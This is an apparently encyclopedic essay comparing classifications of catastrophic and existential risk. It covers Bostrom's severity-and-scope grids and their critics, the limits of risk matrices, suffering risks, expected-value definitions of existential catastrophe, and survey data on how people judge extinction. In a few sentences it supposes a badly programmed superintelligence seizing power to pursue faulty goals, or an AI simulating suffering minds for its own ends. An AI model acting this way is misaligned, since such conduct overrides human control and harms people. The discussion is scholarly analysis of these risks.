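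But they produce quite different groupings. Torres's version puts lifelong enslavement in the same column as a stolen car, because people survive both, while Bostrom's puts it with death. If the axis is meant to measure how badly people fare, Bostrom's grouping seems clearly better, since most people would consider lifelong enslavement much closer to death than to theft.

Torres's treatment of existential risk has the same problem. In January Torres reserved the term for harms that were global, trans-generational and terminal. By February Torres thought some survivable disasters deserved it too, because a permanent worldwide tyranny could close off the future as effectively as extinction, and humanity could neither recover nor learn from it. Existential risks in the revised scheme therefore occupy one whole cell and part of another. Someone has to decide which "endurable" disasters are bad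 enough to qualify, because the scheme's two degrees of severity don't distinguish among them.

The remaining complaint is that permanence is counted twice, since trans-generational scope in the 2008 grid already includes it. Torres calls the resulting definition of existential risk tautological, but "redundant" would be more accurate, because the definition still excludes permanent losses that are not drastic. Bostrom's 2013 wording keeps the redundancy, but none of his examples end up in the wrong cell as a result.

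The January article contains a more interesting objection to the word "permanent". If a disaster crippled civilisation for millions or even billions of years and humanity then recovered, the damage would not be permanent, so the disaster would not count as existential. The 2013 grid partly avoids this problem by requiring a harm to affect only "almost all" future generations. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, as Bostrom supposes, and humanity never leaves it, a collapse lasting 990 million years would blight about 99 per cent of that future and belong in the pan-generational row, while one lasting 5 million years would blight half a per cent and be trans-generational. But Bostrom's written definition of existential risk still requires "permanent" destruction of potential, so the longer collapse meets the grid's scope requirement but not the definition.

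### Whose recovery counts

Some critics object to the moral attitude behind the labels more than to their logic. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods criticise Bostrom for calling mass suffering "endurable" on the ground that "humanity could eventually recover". They think this comes "dangerously close to rationalizing" the suffering of oppressed peoples, because it means judging what happened to them by whether somebody else survived.

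They quote from the end of Bostrom's sentence about a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, but do not mention the Reich. They also leave out his warning in the previous sentence that endurable does not mean acceptable, and his note in parentheses afterward that such events could be terminal for individuals and ethnic groups.

These caveats answer the charge that Bostrom makes light of such a regime. They even put its victims in the 2002 grid's most severe column, alongside human extinction. But they don't fully justify the label, because the main classification records what happens to humanity, while the people the regime murders appear only in a bracket. Bostrom could have given the Reich two entries of equal standing, as with the pandemic above. His 2013 grid goes further than the caveats by placing a short-lived global tyranny in the crushing column.

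Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide should count as an existential risk. They write that its perpetrators want to permanently remake the human condition by eliminating some ways of being human, which would fit Bostrom's own definition of a permanent limit on humanity's potential. They draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that totalitarian ideologies aim to transform human nature. They also cite Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already experienced much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration.

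The perpetrators' intentions support a weaker conclusion than the one Schuster and Woods draw. A genocidal regime that conquered the world and could never be removed might well be an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's definition already allows for that. But most genocidal regimes have fallen far short of permanent world conquest, and the grid classifies events by their outcomes, whatever the perpetrators intended.

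The point about ways of being human is stronger, because when a people is destroyed, its language and knowledge may be lost to everyone who comes later. Bostrom's 2013 grid has a cell for such losses, labelled pan-generational and endurable, with the destruction of cultural heritage as its example. A genocide could therefore be entered both there and under local and crushing. The second entry would record a permanent loss to humanity without claiming that the rest of humanity had lost its future.

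In a notorious passage just after the grid in the 2002 paper, Bostrom lists disasters that people have lived through, including Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. He grants that these events are tragic for "the people immediately affected", but says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods find the remark callous, and think a standard that excludes every catastrophe in recorded history is too high to be useful.

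Bostrom explains the metaphor in his next sentence, claiming that these disasters have neither determined the long-term fate of the species nor significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. The first claim is plausible, and it is all he needs to distinguish them from existential risks. He offers no evidence for the second, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure such a total. His classification doesn't depend on the second claim, since a disaster could add enormously to human suffering and still leave humanity's future intact. Omitting it would also have made the passage less offensive.

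A graph in the 2013 paper revived the dispute. It plots world population over the last century, and Bostrom observes in the caption that the 1918 influenza, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". Schuster and Woods accept that he is not denying historic suffering, but they accuse him of using the curve to confirm his definition and of reducing humanity to a data point.

Bostrom's argument in the text is somewhat different. He warns against imagining an existential catastrophe as something slightly worse than the worst events of the twentieth century, and adds that even a steep fall in the curve would miss the main point, which is the loss of the future. Still, a population curve shows only how many people are alive, not how they live or die, so it can't support the earlier claim about total suffering. On the horizontal axis of his own grid, the Holocaust belongs as far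 to the right as extinction does.

The choice of category also affects which research seems relevant. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a search of the academic database Scopus found about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but 7,166 on genocide. They accuse existential risk researchers of largely ignoring genocide research, although it deals with how people come to destroy one another on a large scale and how others might stop them.

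## What the grid ranks, and outcomes worse than extinction

The dispute over where genocide belongs is partly about which harms are worse, and the grid ranks only some pairs of harms. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that risks of equal probability become more serious towards the upper right of the diagram. In other words, one cell outranks another if it is higher on one axis and at least as high on the other. A genocide therefore outranks a fatal car crash, which is equally severe but narrower in scope, and a global dark age outranks a recession in one country.

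The rule doesn't rank two cells when one is higher up and the other is further right. On the 2002 grid, a conventional world war is global and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The war has wider scope but the genocide is more severe, and the grid doesn't specify how to weigh scope against severity. Mathematicians call a ranking with gaps like this a partial order.

When the grid doesn't rank two harms, people can often still decide which is worse by using information that the grid leaves out, as with the fatal car crash and the congestion from one extra vehicle. The lack of a ranking doesn't mean that the harms are equally bad or hard to compare.

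### Counting the gaps

Two cells can be incomparable only if they differ in both row and column. Any two rows and any two columns cross in four cells, which form the corners of a rectangle. The top right corner outranks the bottom left one, but the rule can't rank the top left against the bottom right. Each choice of two rows and two columns therefore produces exactly one incomparable pair. For a grid with *m* rows and *n* columns, the number of such pairs is

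m(m − 1)/2 × n(n − 1)/2.

The 2002 grid has three incomparable pairs, because there are three ways to choose two rows and one way to choose two columns. It doesn't rank genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, or one person's death against either the thinning of the ozone layer or a recession. The same method gives the figures for the later grids.

| Grid | Rows × columns | All pairs of cells | Incomparable pairs | Share |
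|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3 × 2 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 2008 | 4 × 3 | 66 | 18 | 27% |
| 2013 | 5 × 3 | 105 | 30 | 29% |

Each revision added distinctions and left a larger share of the pairs unranked. If the grid kept gaining rows and columns, that share would approach one half.

None of these gaps involves existential risks. In the 2013 grid, their cell has nothing above it or to its right, so it outranks the other 14 cells. That ranking was enough for Bostrom's purpose, but it is less useful to a government that must choose between preparing for a pandemic and preventing a genocide.

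### What carries over from the critique of risk matrices

Filling the gaps with numbers can produce an absurd ranking. If someone numbers the rows of the 2013 grid from 1 to 5 and the columns from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two, the destruction of one Picasso painting scores 5, a recession scores 4 and a fatal car crash scores 3.

Scores of this kind are common in engineers' risk matrices. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these matrices and found four kinds of limitation. Some of these limitations also apply to Bostrom's grid, although it has no probability axis.

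A matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company counts a yearly probability above 10 per cent as "high" and a loss above $1 million as "large". An 11 per cent chance of losing $1.1 million meets both thresholds and has an expected loss of $121,000. A 9 per cent chance of losing $10 million meets only the loss threshold, so it gets a lower rating, even though its expected loss is $900,000.

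Bostrom's rule avoids many of these errors because it doesn't trade one axis against the other, but it can still misrank two harms that share a row or column. Suppose "endurable" covers harms of 1 to 100 units per person. A global harm of 1 unit to each of 4 billion people totals 4 billion units, while a local harm of 90 units to each of 100 million people totals 9 billion. The rule ranks the global harm higher because both are endurable, even though the local harm is more than twice as large.

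This reversal can't happen if one harm is in both a higher row and a column further right than the other, provided that affecting more people or treating them worse always makes a harm greater. Only 30 of the 105 pairs of cells in the 2013 grid meet this stricter condition. In another 45, the two cells share a row or column, so a harm in the higher-ranked cell isn't guaranteed to be greater than a harm in the other.

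Cox also found that matrices have poor resolution. Typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10 per cent. That figure doesn't apply to Bostrom's grid, because it depends on how matrices combine frequency with severity. But the grid does have the problem Cox calls range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating. For example, destroying a people of 500 and destroying a people of 5 million both count as local and crushing, and the 1918 influenza is in the same cell as the thinning of the ozone layer.

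His best-known result is that matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe risks tend to be rarer. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the argument, notes that this pattern is quite common in practice. The result doesn't apply directly to a grid without frequencies, but a similar problem could arise if someone scored the cells as above and the harms being compared were mostly either widespread and mild or narrow and severe.

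The remaining two limitations apply to Bostrom's grid almost unchanged. Cox argues that nobody can objectively categorise the severity of uncertain consequences, and that different users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. This can happen on Bostrom's grid, as in the earlier examples of ageing and universal infertility. Cox also argues that a matrix's categories can't guide an effective allocation of resources. Bostrom's grid is even less able to do so, because it omits probability as well as the cost of countermeasures.

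Despite such criticism, risk matrices are increasingly common in public warning systems around the world, where they can produce perverse warnings, according to *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025). The paper proposes basing warnings on probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be.

### Cosmic scope and hellish severity

Range compression matters most in the corner cell for existential risks. On the 2013 grid, that cell contains both painless extinction and a permanent, worldwide slave state, which many people would consider much worse. The "cosmic" and "hellish" categories, which Bostrom and Cirkovic put in brackets, would allow finer distinctions.

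The extra category on the vertical axis is "cosmic". A cosmic disaster would end humanity's future and also prevent intelligent or self-aware beings from arising anywhere in our future light cone, the region of space and time that events here can still influence. If only humans died out, other intelligent species might still evolve on Earth or elsewhere.

The extra category on the horizontal axis is "hellish", for states worse than death or non-existence. Bostrom and Cirkovic give permanent and extreme slavery or mind control as examples. They say only that *many* theories of value allow for such states. Someone who thinks any life is better than none would leave the column empty.

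With these bracketed additions, the 2013 grid would have six rows and four columns, and 90 of its 276 pairs of cells would be incomparable. Extinction, which is pan-generational and crushing, would no longer be at the top. It would still outrank the same 14 cells, but three cells would outrank it and six would be incomparable with it. One of those six, global and hellish, would describe torture of everyone alive that later ended.

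### Suffering risks

Bostrom placed no concrete outcome in the hellish column. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, take this to imply that he still considered extinction the worst outcome. They disagree, and redraw the grid with two rows and three columns. Their grid puts extended torture followed by death to the right of death in the personal row, and a "global hellscape" to the right of extinction in the global row.

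Sotala and Gloor's evidence that people can suffer fates worse than death comes partly from medicine. In one survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most rated being unable to get out of bed or depending on a feeding tube as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that these patients were predicting how they would feel in conditions they may not have experienced, and add that some people choose euthanasia where it is legal. This is good evidence that many people put some lives below zero, but it doesn't show where a whole civilisation would fall below zero, because its members would have very different lives.

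Risks of suffering on this scale are called suffering risks, or s-risks. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Althaus and Gloor say that the writer Brian Tomasik essentially coined the term in 2013. They object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk groups events that cause vast suffering with events that merely end humanity or limit its potential.

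In 2016 and 2017, the definition of an s-risk required suffering that vastly exceeded all the suffering on Earth so far. Since a 2019 revision, Althaus and Gloor have instead required "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, meaning significant relative to the future suffering that people can expect and could influence. Under the revised definition, an event could cause more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth and still not qualify, if that expected future suffering is large enough.

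Daniel (2017), in the introductory talk *S-risks*, gives s-risks the largest possible scope and severity, which puts them in the cosmic, hellish corner of the grid. The talk uses factory farming as a rough guide to the severity. The Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* extends only the severity axis and keeps the scope trans-generational. Sotala and Gloor's own chart has "global" as its widest scope, so the three sources use three different rows.

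"Cosmic" also means something different when applied to s-risks. A cosmic disaster in Bostrom and Cirkovic's sense prevents minds from coming into existence, while an s-risk could create enormous numbers of them. *S-risks fates worse than extinction* describes a risk that affects more beings than would otherwise exist and makes their lives worse than non-existence. Its scope therefore includes victims who would never have lived without the disaster.

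The astronomical numbers come from an estimate, cited by Sotala and Gloor, that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Most of the scenarios assume that artificial minds can suffer, which philosophers still dispute. Daniel suggests that people might create sentient machines that couldn't communicate their distress, or that a powerful AI might simulate suffering minds to learn something useful for its goals. Conflict could also cause vast suffering even if no one valued that suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, calls unintended cases "incidental" and deliberate harm "agential", and adds "natural" s-risks, which occur without any agent's intervention.

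### Whether an s-risk must be existential

Daniel introduces s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still describes them that way. Considering a temporary disaster is a simple way to test this claim.

Suppose that in the far future 10²⁵ artificial minds suffer terribly for a century. Their owners then free them, and a flourishing civilisation lasts for another billion years. The disaster would contain 10²⁷ years of misery. All the humans who have ever lived, roughly 10¹¹ people, have had at most about 10¹³ years of life between them. The century would therefore contain about a hundred trillion times as much suffering as human history could have, even if every moment of every human life had been equally bad. (The definition also counts animals, whose total suffering nobody knows.)

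This would be an s-risk on the 2017 definitions unless past animal suffering was extraordinarily large. Sotala and Gloor include suffering "at some point in time" in their category of astronomical suffering outcomes. But it would not be an existential risk, because almost all later generations would live well and civilisation would keep its potential. On the extended grid, it is global and hellish, so the grid does not rank it against extinction.

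Permanent suffering need not be an existential risk either. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, a ratio of one to ten billion. They count it as an s-risk but not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would be better still if the unhappy beings were happy. In a section updated in 2019, Daniel qualifies the earlier claim with a less lopsided example, in which suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness the rest. Someone could regard this as humanity's full potential if they think the happiness outweighs the suffering, but would probably consider the future ruined if they think it doesn't.

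| Outcome | S-risk (2017 wording)? | Existential risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Painless human extinction | No | Yes |
| A century of suffering for 10²⁵ minds, then recovery | Yes, unless past animal suffering was larger | No |
| 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones | Yes | No, for Althaus and Gloor |
| Suffering in a quarter of the universe, happiness in the rest | Yes | Depends on one's values |
| Permanent torment for almost everyone who will ever live | Yes | Yes |

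Existential risks and s-risks overlap, but neither category contains the other. Existential risk concerns the loss of a good future, while s-risk concerns the amount of suffering in a future, which might also contain a great deal of good.

### Why some authors rank survival below extinction

One can argue that some forms of survival are worse than extinction without relying on an unusual moral theory. Sotala and Gloor assign +1 to a mostly happy life, −1 to a mostly unhappy one and 0 to non-existence. If 6 billion people have unhappy lives and 4 billion have happy ones, the total is −2 billion, which is worse than the 0 of an empty world.

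They call this a net suffering outcome if it is true at some point, and a *pan-generational* net suffering outcome if it is true of all the people who will ever live, taken together. In their view, a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, might accept the first if it led to a much happier future but would avoid the second in all circumstances. That last claim follows if every life scores +1 or −1. It may not follow if lives differ realistically in intensity, because a large minority of ecstatic lives could outweigh a small majority of slightly unhappy ones.

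Suffering-focused authors give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some think making existing people happy matters more than adding happy people, so the non-existence of future generations is not much of a loss. Others hold that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for torture. A third view, with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, is that happiness is the absence of suffering, in which case an empty universe lacks nothing.

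Althaus and Gloor express such differences as a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. By a person's values, preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds their rate. In the future with 10³⁵ happy beings, the ratio is ten billion to one if the happiness and suffering are equally intense. Someone whose rate is a thousand to one would much prefer that future to extinction, while someone who thinks nothing can compensate for torture would prefer extinction.

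The ratio is also in dispute. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable figures in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, have put it at a million to one. They consider this far too high, but think the expected ratio is probably above one if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally.

In a comment on *S-risk FAQ*, a reader objects to how suffering-focused views rank an empty world against two populated ones. A view that weighs happiness against suffering places the empty world between the two. The suffering-focused view, as the reader describes it, ranks the empty world first, even above a world where happiness greatly outweighs suffering. That seems a serious problem for the suffering-focused view.

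Another reader replies by citing Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. It starts from the plausible idea that adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a world worse, and concludes that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. The reply shows that adding up happiness has unwelcome results too, but it doesn't make the empty world more attractive.

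Sotala and Gloor also cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who finds it remarkably difficult to turn the idea that creating happy people is morally neutral into an acceptable theory of which outcomes are better. They note that some versions of the idea avoid this problem, but only by holding that a new life is neutral if it contains no suffering or frustrated desires, and bad otherwise.

Even someone who ranks s-risks as the worst outcomes need not give them priority. Daniel notes that "worst" here refers only to scope and severity, while a sensible choice also depends on how likely a risk is, how easily people can reduce it and how many people are already working on it. He therefore rejects the argument that preventing s-risks is best just because they are the worst risks. He thinks s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni, however, concedes that the worst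 s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which on some views weakens the case for putting them first.

The two camps can still agree on some policies. Althaus and Gloor want people who focus on suffering to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive, partly because anyone unsure about ethics has a reason to keep humanity's options open. Sotala and Gloor propose looking for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Daniel thinks some work on AI safety already reduces both, whereas disaster shelters might prevent extinction but would do little to improve survivors' future. His toy example of the reverse is a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after a thousand years, which would prevent long-lasting s-risks but do little to reduce extinction risk.

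## Existential risk as a class of its own

The far corner of the grid, which contains existential risks, includes more than extinction. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a disaster that leaves survivors can also be existential, but only if the loss of potential is both permanent and drastic. This excludes a dark age that ends, because the loss isn't permanent, and the destruction of one painting, because the loss isn't drastic.

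In Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life" is deliberately broader than "human beings". If people evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with anyone alive today, he wouldn't call that extinction, and he thinks such a change might be very desirable. By "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Machines with no inner experience might be capable of all this, so if they replaced humanity, intelligent life would not have died out in his sense. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) adds the word "sentient" to her best version of an extinction-based definition, which would count that replacement as extinction.

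### Bangs, whimpers and their successors

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, a fairly sudden accident or attack wipes out intelligent life, for example when someone releases an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings. For example, civilisation might collapse after using up the easily extracted coal, oil and minerals that its successors would need to rebuild.

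In a shriek, people reach posthumanity but get only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In one of Bostrom's examples, a mind copied from a brain into a computer makes itself ever more intelligent, gains power over everyone else and arranges the world to suit itself. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what people value. For example, colonists might race one another across space until the only ones left are those who put all their resources into sending out more colonists.

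These classes don't cover slow extinction, because a bang has to be sudden. If universal infertility ended humanity over a century, that would be too slow for a bang, and it wouldn't be a crunch either, because human life continues in a crunch. A single cause can also appear in two classes. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence as a bang, because it might kill everyone, and again as a shriek, because it might take over and pursue the faulty goals its makers gave it.

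The classes of 2013 ignore speed. They depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, and in what condition.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An asteroid several kilometres wide kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks technological change for good |
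| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Unconscious machines replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently | Hostile aliens destroy a flourishing civilisation |

The three versions of permanent stagnation are collapse without recovery, a levelling off of progress ("plateauing"), and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Bostrom has doubts about the endless cycle because it needs a cause that is always strong enough to destroy civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone, whatever each civilisation learns from the last one's failure. Each round could also end the cycle, through either maturity or extinction. If the chance of that were 10 per cent per round, the chance that the cycle would continue beyond 50 rounds would be about half a per cent.

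A flawed realization can be poor from the start, or excellent at first but short-lived, as when a mature civilisation splits into factions that can never reunite. Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness, since all anyone can do about it now is help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

People can recognise extinction and stagnation without a moral theory, but they need one to recognise the other two classes. A "dismal" future contains only a small part of the value it could have had, and how much value a future contains depends on what one cares about. Bostrom accepts this, and he also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one.

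### When potential is only partly lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start from the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, which counts only extinction. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the simplest definition, the catastrophe occurs at the eruption, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord place it at the takeover, because extinction was only a matter of time after that. Under Bostrom's definition, it also occurs at the takeover.

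Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss of potential, which makes it hard to apply to a totalitarian takeover that leaves a slight chance of escape. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out an event that people should try to avoid for the same reasons as one with no escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that "potential isn't binary" and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

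Greaves develops this into a formula. In simplified notation, let V be the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, V(C) its expected value if some event C happens, and V(X) its expected value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

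Suppose the future is now worth 100 units and would be worth 0 after extinction. A regime that leaves a 5 per cent chance of escape to an equally good future, and is otherwise worthless, reduces the expected value to 5. This loss of 95 units qualifies as an existential catastrophe even at the stricter setting. If the chance of escape later disappears, people lose all of the remaining 5 units, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, the value jumps back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential "eucatastrophe", a word J. R. R. Tolkien coined for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

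Awkwardly, the formula allows several smaller losses to do as much combined damage as an existential catastrophe without any of them counting as one. Three events that each destroy 40 per cent of the remaining value would leave about 22 units out of 100, yet none would be an existential catastrophe even at the 50 per cent threshold.

It also matters whether "if C happens" refers to what C would bring about or to what people should infer from learning of it. Greaves leans towards the first reading, using the example of a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects still have good reason to hope that they can overthrow it. Discovering the truth should make them far more pessimistic about the future, but the discovery would only reveal a catastrophe that had already happened.

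Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) again uses the language of potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", such definitions are equivalent in theory to definitions by expected value. The wording still matters in practice, because "destruction" sounds all-or-nothing, whereas expected value can fall by any amount.

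### A long collapse and a comfortable plateau

Suppose a war destroys civilisation, the survivors live by subsistence farming for 10,000 years, and their descendants then rebuild and flourish. About 400 generations would have had much harder lives than people today. This would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity recovered. The collapse would last 0.001% of the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom describes even a delay of several million years as "brief" on the scale that matters for humanity's potential.

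By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, whether the war was an existential catastrophe depends on how likely recovery was when civilisation fell. If the chance was 90 per cent, the war removed about a tenth of the future's expected value and doesn't qualify. If it was 5 per cent, the war was an existential catastrophe, and the eventual recovery was a eucatastrophe. A definition that depended on whether civilisation eventually recovered would be of little use to people living ten years after the war, who couldn't know the outcome, though it may seem odd to call something "existential" when humanity got over it. Under all these definitions, the war posed an existential *risk* beforehand if nobody could be sure of recovery.

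In 2002 Bostrom mentioned a much stricter standard, under which a desirable future must include most of the people alive now, but he left open whether to adopt it. By that standard, even a smooth transition to posthumanity would come too late if it took eighty years, unless medicine kept those people alive or freezing preserved their bodies. A delay of 10,000 years would certainly count as existential.

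A comfortable plateau is the reverse case, since it meets the definition of existential risk but doesn't fit the grid. Suppose 10 billion people live in health and peace, with technology slightly better than today's, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. This would have been a crunch in Bostrom's 2002 classification, and it is plainly plateauing in his 2013 one. It doesn't fit the corresponding cell of the 2013 grid, though, because nobody's life gets worse. Bostrom says stagnation involves "pan-generational crushing", but that follows only if one compares people's lives with what they could otherwise have had, and his definition of "crushing" for the grid doesn't mention that comparison.

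Under a definition by expected value, the verdict depends on how much better a larger future would be. The plateau would contain about 10¹⁷ lives of a hundred years each. One of Bostrom's lower estimates for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² such lives. Someone who judges futures by adding up lives would conclude that the plateau achieves one part in a thousand trillion of what was possible, and is almost as great a loss as extinction.

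Most people would find that hard to believe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people. It notes that, by ordinary moral intuition, this future has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible one. Science still advances in this utopia, so it isn't quite a plateau, but the same intuition implies that a good plateau would be much better than extinction.

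| Definition | Collapse of 10,000 years | Comfortable plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable |
| Bostrom, 2002 | No | Yes, a crunch |
| Bostrom, 2013 | No | Yes, permanent stagnation |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | Only if recovery was unlikely at the outset | Depends on the value of a larger future |
| Ord, 2020 | No, if the potential survived | Yes, if potential includes that larger future |

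### No second attempt

People learned to manage most dangers, such as fires, epidemics and wars, by living through them many times. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this trial and error has shaped both human intuitions and human institutions. Precautions against an existential catastrophe have to work the first time, because afterwards either no one is left or the survivors can never make up the loss.

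Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work, ordered a study of the question. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding whether to run the test could not yet rule it out.

Acting in advance has its own dangers. In 2013 Bostrom warned that governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at foresight might increase the total risk. He also expected the world to invest too little in prevention, because most of the people who would benefit haven't been born and can't pay for it, so even a world government would capture only a small fraction of the benefit.

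Trial and error is also a bad way to learn about a war that kills 99 per cent of people, even if the survivors recover. Extinction differs from such a war because it also ends humanity's future. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction could forfeit almost the whole of civilised history.

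Bostrom estimated the size of that loss in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, they live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. If an existential catastrophe would destroy that many lives, lowering its probability by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. He also estimates 10⁵² lives for minds running on computers. He writes that even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His numbers give 10³⁰. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it shows that intuition is little help with quantities this large.

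The calculation also assumes that humanity, if it survives the present danger, will live out the rest of its potential future. If every century instead carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 10¹⁰ lives, a million times fewer than 10¹⁶. Bostrom would reply that the risk should fall sharply after technological maturity, when humanity has settled many planets and has few dangerous technologies left to discover. That may be right, but the figure of 10¹⁶ then depends on a forecast that the risk will fall and stay low.

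Bostrom uses such figures to derive a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, not as an absolute principle. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so every action has the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to reduce that risk.

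### The distance to the next cell

The grid ranks existential risks highest but doesn't show how much worse they are than other risks. In a world of 8 billion people, Parfit's war with survivors kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills 80 million more. If only those deaths count, the difference between the war and extinction is about a hundredth as large as the difference between peace and the war. If 10¹⁶ future lives count too, it is more than a million times as large. Each disaster stays in the same cell of the grid under either theory of value.

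Bostrom grants that the badness of an existential catastrophe, and the priority of preventing one, may vary substantially between moral theories. He also gives reasons for concern that don't involve adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. People might also have a duty to pass on what they inherited, or simply have strong preferences that extinction would frustrate. These considerations support putting existential risk at the top of the grid, but they don't show how many times worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser one. Bostrom also notes James Lenman's opposing argument that it largely doesn't matter when humankind dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

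### Testing Parfit's prediction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested whether most people see the comparison as Parfit expected. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78 per cent judged human extinction to be bad. Asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, participants gave an average answer of 6 on a seven-point scale.

The main experiments used Parfit's three outcomes, but replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and had the lesser disaster kill 80 per cent of people instead of 99, which made recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last were then asked which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent disaster or the one between that disaster and extinction. Schubert and colleagues describe people who chose the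 second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras, and another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the "utopia" version, survivors would have a very long future that was better than today "in every conceivable way", even if they first had to recover from the 80 per cent disaster. The table covers only participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, and gives the share of them who found extinction uniquely bad.

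| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
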